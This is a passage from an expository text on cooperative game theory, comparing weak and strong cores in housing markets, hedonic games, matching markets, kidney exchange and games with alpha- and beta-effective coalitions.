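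There is no other competitive allocation if there are no ties. In any competitive allocation, nobody spends more than their own object is worth. The objects bought and the objects sold are the same objects, so the totals are equal and everyone spends exactly what they earn. The owners of the most expensive objects can afford anything, so they get their favourites. These must also be among the most expensive objects, so these owners trade with each other in cycles, and top trading cycles would form the same ones. Once they have left, we can repeat the argument for the next highest price. (If several cycles form in one round, it doesn't matter which leaves first, because each stays intact until it leaves.)

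Let $x$ be this allocation. To show that no coalition weakly blocks it, suppose that a coalition $T$ can make member $j$, who left in round $k$, better off. The object $j$ now gets must have left in an earlier round, along with its owner, who is also in $T$. The members of $T$ who left before round $k$ have therefore lost one of their objects to $j$, so at least one of them must now take an object that left in round $k$ or later. That member could have chosen this object earlier but chose another, and is now worse off because there are no ties. So $T$ doesn't weakly block $x$.

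We still have to rule out every other allocation $y$. Let $C$ be the first cycle to leave whose members don't all get the same objects in $y$ as in $x$. The members of earlier cycles get the same objects in both allocations, so in $y$ the members of $C$ can get only objects that were still available when $C$ left. In $x$, they each get their favourite of those objects. They can trade among themselves as in $x$, which makes at least one of them better off than in $y$ and none of them worse off, so they weakly block $y$.

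This last part of the proof also settles a question from Shapley and Scarf, who wondered whether the weak core might contain noncompetitive allocations that no competitive allocation weakly dominates. Without ties it can't, because $x$ weakly dominates every other allocation.

### What changes when agents are indifferent

Now suppose agents 1 and 3 both want $b$ most and their own object next, while agent 2, who owns $b$, is indifferent among the three objects. Three of the six allocations give agent 1 or agent 3 an object worse than their own. The other three are $(a,b,c)$, where no one trades; $(b,a,c)$, where agents 1 and 2 swap; and $(a,c,b)$, where agents 2 and 3 swap.

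All three allocations are in the weak core. Agent 2 can never gain, so no strongly blocking coalition includes agent 2, and agents 1 and 3 cannot gain by trading with each other. None of the allocations is in the strong core. Agents 1 and 2 weakly block the no-trade allocation by swapping. After either swap, agent 2 and the agent left out weakly block, as in the shared-partner game.

The strong core is therefore empty again, but here even no trade is in the weak core. Agent 2 is content to keep $b$, whereas player 2 in the shared-partner game wants a partner and would join a strong block against no trade.

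We can still use top trading cycles if we first break the ties in some way. The proof that the outcome is in the weak core still holds, because each agent still takes one of their favourites from the objects available. In this market, agent 2 might point to agent 1, agent 3 or themselves, and these choices produce the three weak core allocations. The proof for the strong core fails because it requires a member who takes an object that left later to be worse off, and agent 2 is equally well off with $c$ instead of $a$.

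All three allocations are also competitive. No trade is competitive when $b$ costs more than $a$ and $c$, because agents 1 and 3 then can't afford $b$ and agent 2 already has an object as good as any other. A competitive allocation can therefore be inefficient.

No way of breaking ties always avoids this, as the original version of the five-agent market shows. There, agent 3 is indifferent between $d$ and $e$. If agent 3 points to the owner of $e$, the outcome is $(a,c,e,d,b)$ as before, but agent 3 would be just as happy with $d$, and agent 4 would rather have $e$. If agent 3 points to the owner of $d$, agents 1, 2, 3 and 4 form a cycle and the outcome is $(b,c,d,a,e)$. Agent 3 would then be just as happy with $e$, and agent 5 would rather have $d$.

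Alcalde-Unzu and Molis show that neither of the improved allocations is competitive. In $(b,c,e,a,d)$, for example, agent 1 gets $b$ and agent 4 gets $a$. Everybody spends exactly what they earn, so $b$ must cost as much as $a$, and $a$ as much as $d$. But agent 5 buys $d$ and prefers $b$, which has the same price. So in some markets, every competitive allocation could be changed to make someone better off without making anyone worse off.

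Roth and Postlewaite found a stranger effect of ties. Agents 1 to 4 own $a$ to $d$, with these rankings, where brackets mark a tie:

| Agent | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | $(b,d), a, c$ |
| 2 | $a, c, b, d$ |
| 3 | $a, (b,d), c$ |
| 4 | $a, c, d, b$ |

The allocation $(b,a,d,c)$ consists of two swaps and is competitive if $a$ and $b$ cost more than $c$ and $d$. Every agent is indifferent between it and $(d,a,b,c)$, which isn't competitive. This one is a single four-way trade, so all four objects would have to cost the same, and then agent 4 would buy $a$. Whether an allocation is competitive can thus depend on who trades with whom, even when every agent is equally satisfied either way. Neither core has this defect, since blocking depends only on how much the agents like what they get.

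As Biró and colleagues explain, the strong core always lies inside the set of competitive allocations, which lies inside the weak core. We can prove the second inclusion with prices. If every member of a coalition preferred a new object to their competitive one, each new object would have to cost more than the object its recipient owned, because otherwise the recipient would have bought it. But the coalition only redistributes its own objects, so their total price can't change. To prove the first inclusion, we use the prices given by the existence condition for the strong core.

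### Quint and Wako's condition

*On Houseswapping, the Strict Core, Segmentation, and Linear Programming* (Quint and Wako, 2004) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for the strong core to be non-empty when agents can be indifferent between objects. The condition uses a graph with arrows from each agent to the owners of all their favourite objects. An *absorbing set* is a group of agents in which the arrows lead from any member to any other and no arrow leads out of the group. There is always at least one. A single agent whose only favourite is their own object forms an absorbing set.

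Under Quint and Wako's condition, we check whether the members of an absorbing set can divide their own objects so that each of them gets a favourite. If they can, they leave, and the remaining agents point again. If we can repeat this until everybody has left, the resulting division of the agents into groups is a *top trading segmentation*. The strong core is nonempty exactly when such a segmentation exists. It consists of all the allocations in which each group trades internally and every member gets one of their favourites among the objects still in the market.

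Without ties, each agent has only one arrow, so an absorbing set is a single cycle and its members can all get their favourites. With ties, an absorbing set may contain several overlapping cycles that assign the same object to different agents.

In the three-agent market, agents 1 and 3 point to agent 2, who points to everyone, so all three form one absorbing set. Agents 1 and 3 both need $b$, so the three agents can't all get a favourite, and the strong core is empty. The strong core of the original five-agent market is empty for the same reason. The arrows connect all five agents, but agents 1 and 5 both want only $b$.

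Indifference doesn't always empty the strong core. Suppose that agent 2 in the three-agent market is indifferent between $a$ and $b$ but likes $c$ less. Agents 1 and 2 then form an absorbing set and can swap, and agent 3 then keeps $c$. The only allocation in the strong core is $(b,a,c)$. Agent 3 still wants $b$, but agent 2 would be worse off trading $b$ for $c$. If all three agents are indifferent between all the objects, all six allocations are in the strong core.

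The condition is sufficient because no coalition can weakly block an allocation that follows the segmentation. A member who gains must get an object from a group that left earlier. Some other member who left earlier must then accept an object from a later group. That member is worse off, because all their favourites among the objects then remaining belonged to their own group. The argument is the same as in the market without ties, except that ties can now affect trades, but only inside a group.

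*The strong core of housing markets with partial order preferences* (Schlotter and Mendoza-Cadena, 2026) gives a short proof that this condition is also necessary. Suppose an allocation $x$ is in the strong core, but some agent $i$ in an absorbing set doesn't get a favourite. One of $i$'s arrows points to the owner of a favourite, and from there the arrows lead back to $i$. The agents along this route can trade so that they all get favourites. Agent $i$ gains and none of them loses, so they weakly block $x$, which contradicts $x$ being in the strong core. Everyone in the absorbing set must therefore get a favourite, which is only possible if they trade among themselves. We can then remove them and apply the same argument to the remaining agents.

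It follows that every agent is indifferent between any two allocations in the strong core. In each of them, an agent gets one of their favourites among the same set of remaining objects. All these allocations are also competitive, because if we give all the objects in a group the same price and set lower prices for later groups, everybody gets the best object they can afford.

The condition depends on indifference being transitive, meaning that an agent who is indifferent between $b$ and $c$, and between $b$ and $d$, is also indifferent between $c$ and $d$. Schlotter and Mendoza-Cadena point out that this may not hold for kidney patients who exchange donors. A patient may be unable to say whether a kidney from a younger donor is better than one with a closer tissue match, and such comparisons may not be transitive.

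In their example, agent 1 prefers $c$ to $d$ but can't compare $b$ with either. Agents 1, 2 and 3 form an absorbing set and can trade so that agent 1 gets $b$, agent 2 gets $c$ and agent 3 gets $a$. None of them likes any other object better than the one they get. Agent 4 wants $c$ but has to keep $d$. Since agent 1 doesn't regard $d$ as worse than $b$, agents 1, 3 and 4 can weakly block: agent 1 takes $d$, agent 3 again takes $a$, and agent 4 gets $c$. To rule this out, Schlotter and Mendoza-Cadena require that the agents who leave prefer what they get to every object left behind.

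Quint and Wako's algorithm checks their condition by repeatedly finding an absorbing set and solving a standard matching problem to see whether its members can all get favourites. It either finds a strong core allocation or shows that none exists, in at most on the order of $n^3$ steps. Without ties, top trading cycles takes only time proportional to the length of the agents' rankings.

Sandholtz and Tai (2023), in *House-Swapping with Objective Indifferences*, reduce the running time from order $n^3$ to order $n^2$ for markets where ties arise only because some objects are identical copies. Agents point to types of object, and the condition is that in each group that leaves, the number of agents who want a type equals the number of copies the group owns. The shared-partner game fails this condition because $a$ and $c$ are copies of one type, and two players want the only copy of $b$.

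### Choosing an allocation when agents may lie

So far we have taken the agents' rankings as given, but an organiser usually has to ask for them, and an agent may get a better object by lying. A rule that chooses an allocation for every possible set of reports is *strategy-proof* if no agent can ever gain by misreporting their ranking.

Alvin Roth proved in 1982 that top trading cycles is strategy-proof when there are no ties. Suppose that an agent who tells the truth leaves in round $k$. The cycles that leave before round $k$ don't include this agent, so they form whatever the agent reports, and we can let them leave first. The agent therefore can't get any of the objects in those cycles by lying, and telling the truth already gets the agent their favourite of the remaining objects.

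Many other rules are strategy-proof, including the one that never lets anybody trade. Ma (1994), in *Strategy-Proofness and the Strict Core in a Market with Indivisibilities*, showed that only the rule that always selects the strong core allocation is also Pareto efficient and individually rational. Strategy-proofness and individual rationality concern single agents, and efficiency concerns all agents together, so none of the three requirements refers to coalitions of intermediate size.

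In the five-agent market without ties, the organiser might like to choose $(b,c,e,a,d)$, which gives four agents their favourites. But suppose agent 3 claims to rank their own $c$ immediately after $e$, and agent 5 claims to rank their own $e$ immediately after $b$. An individually rational rule must then give agent 3 either $e$ or $c$, and agent 5 either $b$ or $e$. The only allocations that fit these reports are no trade and the strong core allocation $(a,c,e,d,b)$. No trade is inefficient, so if the rule is also efficient, it must choose the strong core allocation.

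When agent 3 tells the truth and agent 5 still lies, a strategy-proof rule must give agent 3 their favourite, $e$, because they could get it by lying. This leaves only $b$ for agent 5, so the result is again the strong core allocation. The same reasoning gives the same result if agent 5 tells the truth and agent 3 lies. When both tell the truth, each could still get their favourite by lying alone, so the rule must give $e$ to agent 3 and $b$ to agent 5. That leaves $a$ for agent 1, $c$ for agent 2 and $d$ for agent 4. If an organiser insists on $(b,c,e,a,d)$, some agent therefore has a reason to lie, either at these rankings or at those in the earlier steps.

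In *Strategy-Proofness and Essentially Single-Valued Cores*, Sonmez (1999) uses the same device to prove a much more general theorem, which covers marriage markets, the formation of coalitions and networks, and trade in which people own several objects. If a rule in such a model is Pareto efficient, individually rational and strategy-proof, then whenever the strong core is nonempty, the rule must select an allocation in it, and all agents must be indifferent between all the allocations in it. The strong core is *essentially single-valued* if, for all possible preferences, it is nonempty and all agents are indifferent between all its allocations.

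Outside the housing market, the theorem mostly yields impossibility results. In a marriage market with two men and two women, each man may prefer a different woman, and each woman may prefer the man who prefers the other woman. One pairing then gives both men their favourites, the other gives both women theirs, and both pairings are in the strong core. Nobody is indifferent between them, so no rule for marriage markets can have all three properties. Sonmez finds that the same is true for trade in objects once an agent owns more than one object.

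Sonmez also proves a partial converse. If the strong core is essentially single-valued and every allocation outside it is weakly dominated by one inside, no group can lie so that all its members gain. Roth and Postlewaite's theorem shows that the housing market without ties meets both conditions. Takamiya (2003), in *On strategy-proofness and essentially single-valued cores*, proves that essential single-valuedness alone makes every selection from the strong core strategy-proof when the range of possible preferences is rich enough.

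Sonmez assumes that no agent is indifferent between their own object and another one. This excludes the three-agent market where agent 2 doesn't mind which object they get. The theorem also doesn't determine what a rule should choose when the strong core is empty. Alcalde-Unzu and Molis designed rules that keep Ma's three properties in housing markets with any kind of ties. Their rules select a strong core allocation if there is one, and otherwise an efficient allocation in the weak core.

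The rules let agents trade provisionally and stay in the market with their new objects. Agents leave only when they belong to an absorbing set in which everyone already holds a favourite. A priority order of the objects decides where an agent with several favourites points. In the three-agent market, if $a$ has the highest priority, agent 2 first swaps with agent 1, who then leaves with $b$, and the outcome is $(b,a,c)$. If $c$ has the highest priority, the outcome is $(a,c,b)$. The rules avoid the no-trade outcome, but they can choose between agents 1 and 3 only by favouring one object over another.

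Strong core allocations also give agents a reason to bring better objects to the market. Biró and colleagues prove that without ties, if an agent's object rises in other agents' rankings, that agent never receives a worse object in the strong core than before. With ties, this also holds if the strong core is nonempty both before and after the change. In kidney exchange, each patient's object is a donor, so a patient who finds a better donor, or a second one, should not be matched with a worse kidney as a result.

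If organisers maximise the number of transplants, a patient who brings a second donor can end up with a worse kidney. In an example from Biró and colleagues, patients 1, 2 and 3 can trade in a cycle, and patient 3 receives the kidney they prefer. Patient 3 then brings a second donor, who is compatible with patient 4. The organisers can now arrange four transplants instead of three by pairing patient 1 with 2 and patient 3 with 4, but patient 3 gets a worse kidney than before. In simulations with 150 patients and their donors, choosing weak core allocations instead reduced the number of transplants by less than 1%.

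Real exchange programmes may limit how many patients can trade in one cycle, in which case even the weak core can be empty. Suppose three agents rank each other's objects the way the players in the cyclic game rank each other as partners. A three-way trade gives each agent their favourite object, but if only two can trade at a time, the weak core is empty, as it is in that game.

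## Is indifference always what separates the two cores?

In the three-agent housing market without ties, agents 1 and 3 can both gain by moving from $(b,a,c)$ to $(c,a,b)$, but they need agent 2, who gets $a$ in both allocations. A coalition that can block only weakly always includes a member who, like agent 2, would be neither better nor worse off. Strict preferences make the two cores equal only if they rule out such members, and whether they do depends on what the players rank.

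### Players who rank whole coalitions

In a *hedonic game*, an outcome is a partition of the players into coalitions. Each player ranks the coalitions they could belong to and cares only about which one they end up in. A coalition $S$ blocks a partition, strongly or weakly, by leaving to form its own group.

If no player is indifferent between two different coalitions, the two cores are the same. Suppose $S$ weakly blocks a partition, and let $i$ be a member who gains. Then $S$ can't be one of the groups in the partition, because $i$ would already be in it and couldn't gain. So for any other member $j$, $S$ is different from $j$'s present group, and $j$ isn't indifferent between them. Since $j$ isn't worse off in $S$ either, $j$ gains. Every member of $S$ therefore gains, so $S$ strongly blocks the partition.

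The core may still be empty. In an example from the lecture notes *Non-Transferable Utility Games (NTU games)*, each of three players prefers being in a pair to being in the group of three, and prefers the group of three to being alone. They rank their possible partners as in the cyclic game. Every partition is strongly blocked by some pair, so both cores are empty.

The result concerns partitions, but free disposal can still add wasteful payoff vectors to the weak core, as it does in Bhattacharya's two-player game.

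Ties between coalitions can separate the cores even without free disposal. In *Boolean Hedonic Games* (2015), each player finds a coalition either satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and is indifferent between coalitions of the same kind. A weak core partition always exists. To find one, we look for a coalition that would satisfy all its members, let it form, and repeat this with the remaining players until there is no such coalition. Anyone left over stays alone. A strongly blocking coalition would contain only unsatisfied players and satisfy them all, but then the procedure would not have stopped. The strong core can be empty, as in the shared-partner game when the only coalitions players find satisfactory are pairs that include player 2.

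Peters (2017), in *Precise Complexity of the Core in Dichotomous and Additive Hedonic Games*, proves that deciding whether a Boolean hedonic game has a strong core partition is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete. Problems of this type ask whether some choice survives every possible challenge, here whether some partition survives a challenge from every possible coalition. They are probably harder than NP-complete problems, where we can check a proposed solution quickly. A weak core partition, by contrast, always exists in these games. But in *additively separable* games, where each player assigns a number to every other player and values a coalition by the sum, the existence question is $\Sigma_2^p$-complete for both cores.

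Some games have many ties and still always have a strong core partition. Suppose any two players are either friends or enemies, and that player $i$ values a coalition $C$ at

$$n\cdot(\text{number of } i\text{'s friends in } C)-(\text{number of } i\text{'s enemies in } C).$$

Players always prefer a coalition with more friends, and the number of enemies matters only between coalitions with equally many friends. Let two players be in the same group exactly when a chain of friendships connects them. Each player is then with all their friends. Each member of a weakly blocking coalition would still need all their friends, so the coalition would have to consist of one or more whole groups. Joining groups only adds enemies, so nobody could gain.

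In *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games*, Rothe and Schlotter (2025) study players who care how much their friends in a coalition value it, as well as how much they value it themselves. In one version, a player's utility is the average of these values for the player and their friends. In a more altruistic version, the friends' average comes first, and the player's own value only breaks ties. Two further versions use the lowest value instead of the average. For all four, Rothe and Schlotter prove that checking whether a given partition is in the weak core is coNP-complete. They convert any graph into a game and a partition, so that some coalition strongly blocks the partition exactly when the graph contains $k$ points that are all connected to one another. Deciding whether a graph contains such a set of points is a standard NP-complete problem.

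Rothe and Schlotter leave open whether checking the strong core is equally hard. This problem is also in coNP, since one can easily confirm that a given coalition weakly blocks a partition. In their game, a set of $k$ connected points produces a strong block, which is also a weak block. To reuse the construction for the strong core, one would have to show that no weak block exists without such a set, which means also checking coalitions with indifferent members. They also leave open how hard it is to decide whether either core is nonempty.

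### Players who rank what they receive

In the proof for hedonic games, an indifferent member had to be in $S$ already. Agents in the housing market rank objects, not the groups they trade with, so an indifferent member only has to get the same object as before.

The same thing happens when agents own several objects. Echenique, Goel and Lee (2022), in *Stable allocations in discrete economies*, describe three agents who each own a left shoe and a right shoe and are never indifferent between two different pairs. In one weak core allocation, they have these shoes:

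| Agent | Left shoe from | Right shoe from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent 3 | agent 1 |
| 2 | agent 2 | agent 3 |
| 3 | agent 1 | agent 2 |

Agents 1 and 2 would each prefer the other's pair. Both pairs contain a shoe that agent 3 brought to the market, so agents 1 and 2 can't block without agent 3. Agent 3 would keep the same pair and be no better off, so the three agents block weakly but not strongly.

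In these economies, even the weak core can be empty when preferences have no ties. Echenique and colleagues give an example in which the only worthwhile trades are exchanges of one shoe between two agents, and the agents rank their trading partners as in the cyclic game. They also prove that the weak core is nonempty if each agent cares only about how many acceptable objects they get, because such an economy is balanced and Scarf's theorem applies.

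### Marriages and jobs

A *marriage market* has two sides, and each person ranks the people on the other side and the option of staying single. A matching is *stable* if nobody would rather be single than with their partner, and no man and woman prefer each other to what they have. David Gale and Lloyd Shapley showed in 1962 how to find a stable matching. Each man proposes to his favourite woman. Each woman keeps the best acceptable proposal she has received and rejects the others, and the rejected men propose to their next choices. If a man ends up preferring another woman to his wife, that woman has already rejected him, either for someone she prefers or because she would rather be single.

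Without ties in preferences, the weak core and the strong core both consist of exactly the stable matchings. Suppose a coalition weakly blocks a matching and its member $i$ gains. If $i$ gains by becoming single, $i$ alone strongly blocks. Otherwise $i$ has a new partner $j$, who is also in the coalition. Since $j$'s partner has changed and $j$ isn't worse off, $j$ gains too, so $i$ and $j$ together strongly block.

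With ties, $j$ may be indifferent. Bonifacio and colleagues show that the weak core still consists of the stable matchings, and that we can find all of them by breaking the ties in every possible way and collecting the stable matchings of each resulting market. In the shared-partner game, breaking player 2's tie in favour of player 1 matches players 1 and 2, and breaking it in favour of player 3 matches players 2 and 3. Since every market without ties has a stable matching, the weak core is never empty. The strong core is empty in this example. Bonifacio and colleagues take the example from a 1990 book by Roth and Sotomayor, where a firm is indifferent between two workers. In 1994, Robert Irving published an algorithm for marriage markets with ties that finds a strong core matching or shows that there is none.

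A person may also be neither better nor worse off with a new partner because they can't compare the new partner with the old one. Kuvalekar (2022), in *Matching with Incomplete Preferences*, finds that in marriage markets where people can't compare some partners, the strong core may be empty and the weak core may be too large to be useful. The paper proposes a "compromise core" that lies between the two and is never empty.

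Incomparability is harder to remove than indifference, because any small gift turns indifference into a preference. Suppose player 2 in the shared-partner game can't compare players 1 and 3 because one is funnier and the other kinder. A small gift may not make the comparison any easier, so the weak block need not become a strong one.

When one side of the market can have several partners, the cores can differ even without ties or incomparability. Suppose a hospital has two posts, and three doctors, A, B and C, want to work there. The hospital values them at 4, 3 and 2, and values a team at the sum. If it employs A and C, it would like to replace C with B, who would like the job. But it needs A to stay, because it prefers A and C, who are worth 6, to B alone. A keeps the same job and is no better off, so the hospital, A and B block weakly but not strongly.

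If the hospital employs B and C, who are worth 5 together, it won't give them up for A alone, who is worth 4. The weak core therefore contains all three teams of two, and the strong core contains only A and B. The doctors care about having a job but not about who their colleagues are. If they also cared about their colleagues and were never indifferent between two teams, this would be a hedonic game and the two cores would be equal.

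Roth (1985), in *The College Admissions Problem Is Not Equivalent to the Marriage Problem*, studies such markets with colleges and students in place of hospitals and doctors. A hospital's preferences are *responsive* if, whenever two teams differ in only one doctor, it prefers the team with the doctor it ranks higher. A matching is stable if nobody would rather end one of their own matches and no hospital and doctor could both gain by matching with each other, with the doctor filling an empty post or replacing another doctor. Roth states that with responsive preferences and no ties between individuals, the set of stable matchings is the strong core, the core defined by weak domination. Roth and Sotomayor (1989), in *The College Admissions Problem Revisited*, give the same result.

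The proof is much like the one for marriages. If a hospital and a doctor both want such a change, they and the doctors the hospital keeps form a weakly blocking coalition. Conversely, suppose a coalition weakly blocks a matching and nobody would rather end one of their own matches. Then some hospital in the coalition gets a different team that is no worse than its old one. Since its preferences are responsive, the new team must include a doctor who either fills an empty post or replaces somebody the hospital ranks lower. This doctor has changed jobs and isn't worse off, so without ties the doctor gains. The hospital and the doctor both want the change, so the matching wasn't stable.

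Gale and Shapley's procedure also works when hospitals have several posts, so without ties the strong core is never empty. With ties it can be empty, since a hospital with a single post may be indifferent between two doctors. Bonifacio and colleagues prove that the weak core contains every stable matching even with ties, so the weak core is never empty. If workers can also hold several jobs, the strong core may be empty and may differ from the set of stable matchings, as Csáji and colleagues report from earlier work by Charles Blair and Marilda Sotomayor.

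### Owning a share of a house

*The core in the housing market model with fractional endowments* (Yu and Zhang, 2025) shows that even without ties in preferences, the strong core of a housing market can be empty if agents own shares of objects. Owning half of an indivisible object means having a one-half chance of receiving it. One assignment is better for an agent than another if, for every object, it gives the agent at least as high a chance of getting that object or one they prefer, and a higher chance for at least one object. Many assignments are incomparable under this definition. For example, an agent who ranks the objects $a, b, c$ from best to worst cannot compare getting $b$ for sure with an equal chance of $a$ or $c$.

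The definition of blocking therefore has to deal with incomparable assignments. Yu and Zhang assume that a single agent blocks any allocation that isn't at least as good for them as their own shares. They set a stricter condition for larger coalitions, which are harder to coordinate. The usual definitions of weak and strong blocking apply there, so no agent joins a coalition in return for an assignment they can't compare with their present one.

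They give this example, in which nobody is indifferent between two objects:

| Agent | Owns half of each of | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a$ and $c$ | $b, a, d, c$ |
| 2 | $a$ and $c$ | $b, a, d, c$ |
| 3 | $b$ and $d$ | $a, b, c, d$ |
| 4 | $b$ and $d$ | $b, a, d, c$ |

Every agent prefers $a$ and $b$ to $c$ and $d$, and owns shares of $a$ and $b$ that add up to one half. No agent can get more than that without leaving another agent with less, who would block. Agent 4 already has the best assignment this allows, so agent 4 must keep the same shares. Agents 1 and 2 own identical shares, and both want to swap everything they own with agent 3, who is indifferent between them. If agent 3 swaps with one of them, agent 3 and the other weakly block. Agent 3 is in the same position as player 2 in the shared-partner game.

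Agent 3 could also trade half of their shares with each of the other two. Agents 1 and 2 would then get a quarter of every object, and this allocation is in the weak core. It isn't in the strong core, because agent 3 could instead trade everything with agent 1, which would make agent 1 better off and agent 3 no worse off. For the same reason, tossing a coin in the shared-partner game to decide who pairs with player 2 wouldn't give an outcome in the strong core.

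Yu and Zhang prove that the weak core is never empty. They assign numerical utilities to the agents and find market equilibria in which each agent does almost as well as they would with their own shares. They take the limit as the remaining shortfall goes to zero. As in the proof of Scarf's theorem, the absence of strong blocks carries over to the limit. Their method always finds a weak core allocation that gives the same assignment to agents with equal shares and equal rankings. If every agent owns an equal share of every object, the strong core is also nonempty, a result they attribute to Christian Basteck.

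### Countries that count transplants

Csáji and colleagues study the kidney exchange game in which each player has one patient, and also a version in which players, such as countries, have several. A country's payoff is the number of its own patients who receive a transplant, so it is indifferent between any two arrangements that give transplants to the same number of them.

When each player has at most two patients, the weak core is never empty. To find an arrangement in it, Csáji and colleagues first look for a group of players who can get transplants for all their patients by swapping donors among themselves. They set this group aside and repeat the search until no such group is left. They then choose an arrangement that gives transplants to every patient in the groups set aside and has the largest possible number of transplants overall.

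Suppose some coalition strongly blocks this arrangement. The coalition can't include anyone whose patients all have transplants already, so its new swaps must link some of the remaining players in a chain, where the player at each end gets one transplant and those in between get two. Every player in the chain gains, so the players at the ends currently have no transplants and the others have at most one. If there are $k$ players in the chain, at most $k-2$ of the current swaps involve them, and they could replace these with $k-1$ new ones. This would increase the total number of transplants, which is impossible because the total is already as large as it can be.

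The strong core can be empty, but Csáji and colleagues give an algorithm that decides in polynomial time whether it is. Finding the lowest-cost arrangement is easier in the strong core than in the weak core. When swaps have different costs, the problem is NP-hard for the weak core even if each player has one patient, but it can be solved in polynomial time for the strong core if each player has at most two. Whenever the strong core is nonempty, the patients can be divided into groups such that an arrangement is in the strong core exactly when it treats at least a certain number of patients in each group. Standard matching methods can then find the lowest-cost arrangement that meets these minimums.

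With more patients, the weak core can be empty too. Zsuzsanna Jankó suggested an example with three countries that have seven patients each. Together they can arrange at most 16 transplants, and each can arrange 4 by itself. Any two can arrange 12 without the third, split either 6 and 6 or 7 and 5, with either country getting the 7.

In any arrangement, the two countries with the fewest transplants have at most 10 between them. If either has fewer than 4, it can block alone. Otherwise, either both have at most 5, or one has 4 and the other has at most 6. By leaving together, they can get 6 each in the first case, and 5 and 7 in the second, so every arrangement is strongly blocked. The countries face much the same problem as the three towns with the waterworks.

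For players with up to three patients, checking whether an arrangement is in either core is coNP-complete, and deciding whether the strong core is nonempty is coNP-hard. Csáji and colleagues prove that deciding whether the weak core is nonempty is NP-hard when players have up to seven patients. These results are for games with many players. If the number of countries is fixed, all these problems have polynomial-time algorithms, and international programmes usually have between three and eight countries. In Raphaël Collette's simulations with realistic patient data, the weak core was never empty.

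### Comparing the models

The table shows the models in which each core is always nonempty. "No" means the core is empty in some games of that kind. A dash means ties are part of the model.

| Model | Weak core, no ties | Strong core, no ties | Weak core, ties allowed | Strong core, ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonic games in general | no | no (equals weak core) | no | no |
| Boolean hedonic games | – | – | yes | no |
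| Hedonic games with mutual friends and enemies | – | – | yes | yes |
| Marriage markets | yes | yes (equals weak core) | yes | no |
| Hospitals with several posts and responsive preferences | yes | yes (can be smaller) | yes | no |
| Housing market | yes | yes (can be smaller) | yes | no |
| Housing market with shares | yes | no | not covered by Yu and Zhang | no |
| Exchange of several objects per agent | no | no | no | no |
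| Kidney exchange, at most two patients per player | – | – | yes | no |
| Kidney exchange, up to seven patients per player | – | – | no | no |

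## What can a coalition secure if outsiders react?

In the housing market, agents who leave to trade among themselves get the same objects whatever everyone else does. The same is true of a pair in the shared-partner game and of countries that swap kidneys without the others. Often, though, a coalition's payoffs also depend on what outsiders do. If two towns pull out of a joint plan to clean up a lake, they still share the water with the third town, which may keep treating its sewage or stop. We have to assume what the third town will do in order to define $V(S)$ for the other two, but the notation doesn't show that assumption.

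The assumption about how outsiders react determines which payoff vectors a coalition can object with. It is separate from the choice between weak and strong blocking, which determines how much the members must prefer those vectors.

### Alpha- and beta-effectiveness

Aumann began with a game in strategic form, which lists every player's strategies and the payoffs from each combination. The members of $S$ choose a joint strategy $s$ and the outsiders choose a joint strategy $t$, either of which may be a lottery. Let $u_i(s,t)$ be player $i$'s expected payoff. There are then two ways to say that $S$ can achieve a payoff vector $y$:

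- $S$ is *alpha-effective* for $y$ if some $s$ gives every member $i$ at least $y_i$ whatever $t$ the outsiders choose.
- $S$ is *beta-effective* for $y$ if for every $t$ there is some $s$, which may depend on $t$, that gives every member $i$ at least $y_i$.

An alpha-effective coalition can commit itself in advance, while a beta-effective one may need to know what the outsiders are doing. In Aumann's example, players 1 and 2 together choose a row and player 3 chooses a column. The entries are the payoffs to players 1 and 2; player 3's payoffs don't matter.

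| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | $(1,-1)$ | $(0,0)$ |
| Bottom | $(0,0)$ | $(-1,1)$ |

Suppose the pair plays Top with probability $p$ and player 3 plays Left with probability $q$. Player 1's expected payoff is

$$pq-(1-p)(1-q)=p+q-1,$$

and player 2's is the negative of this. The pair is beta-effective for $(0,0)$, because whatever $q$ is, both members get exactly 0 if $p=1-q$.

The pair isn't alpha-effective for $(0,0)$. Whatever $p$ the pair chooses, player 3 can respond with Left, which gives player 2 $-p$, or Right, which gives player 1 $p-1$. These payoffs sum to $-1$, so at least one is negative. With $p=\tfrac12$, for instance, the pair can guarantee its members only $-\tfrac12$ each.

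Under beta-effectiveness, then, $V(S)$ is the quarter-plane with its corner at $(0,0)$. Under alpha-effectiveness it is the smaller part of that quarter-plane on or below the line $x_1+x_2=-1$. Suppose all three players are considering an agreement that would give players 1 and 2 the payoffs in the first column below. Whether the pair blocks it depends on both choices:

| Payoffs to players 1 and 2 | Alpha-effectiveness | Beta-effectiveness |
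|---|---|---|
| $(-0.6,-0.6)$ | blocks strongly | blocks strongly |
| $(0,-1.2)$ | blocks only weakly | blocks only weakly |
| $(-0.4,-0.4)$ | doesn't block | blocks strongly |
| $(0,-0.4)$ | doesn't block | blocks only weakly |
| $(0,0)$ | doesn't block | doesn't block |

Player 3 has power because it can choose whether to hurt player 1 or player 2. If those two could pay each other, this choice wouldn't matter to them, since their payoffs always add up to 0 and the winner could compensate the loser. More generally, a coalition with transferable utility cares only about its total payoff. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it can guarantee as large a total with a well-chosen lottery as it could get by responding to its opponents. Transfers therefore remove the difference between alpha and beta, as they do between the weak core and the strong core.

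The minimax theorem also applies to a single player, who has only one payoff to guarantee, and the grand coalition has no outsiders. A two-player game has no other coalitions, so the two kinds of effectiveness always agree there, with or without transfers.

### Which core is larger?

A joint strategy that works whatever the outsiders do is also a good reply to each of their possible actions, so a coalition that is alpha-effective for some payoffs is also beta-effective for them. Coalitions therefore have at least as many objections under beta-effectiveness. Since the feasible outcomes are the same, the beta-core lies inside the alpha-core. This holds for both kinds of blocking, so there are four cores, of which the weak alpha-core is the largest and the strong beta-core the smallest. On their own, "alpha-core" and "beta-core" refer to the weak versions.

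Both definitions lead to superadditive games, but this takes some work to prove for beta-effectiveness. When $S$ and $T$ merge, each coalition's good reply may depend on what the other does. Aumann used a fixed-point theorem to show that they always have strategies that are good replies to each other.

### Outsiders who don't react

A combination of strategies is a *strong Nash equilibrium* if no coalition can change its own members' strategies so that they all gain while everyone else's strategies stay the same. An ordinary Nash equilibrium has to pass this test only for single players. (The word "strong" refers here to the use of coalitions. A member who is merely indifferent doesn't help to block, so on that point the concept resembles the weak core.)

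A strategy profile is not a strong Nash equilibrium if some coalition has a reply to the outsiders' current strategies that makes all its members better off. A coalition that is beta-effective for better payoffs has such a reply to whatever the outsiders do, including what they are doing now. The payoffs of every strong Nash equilibrium are therefore in the beta-core.

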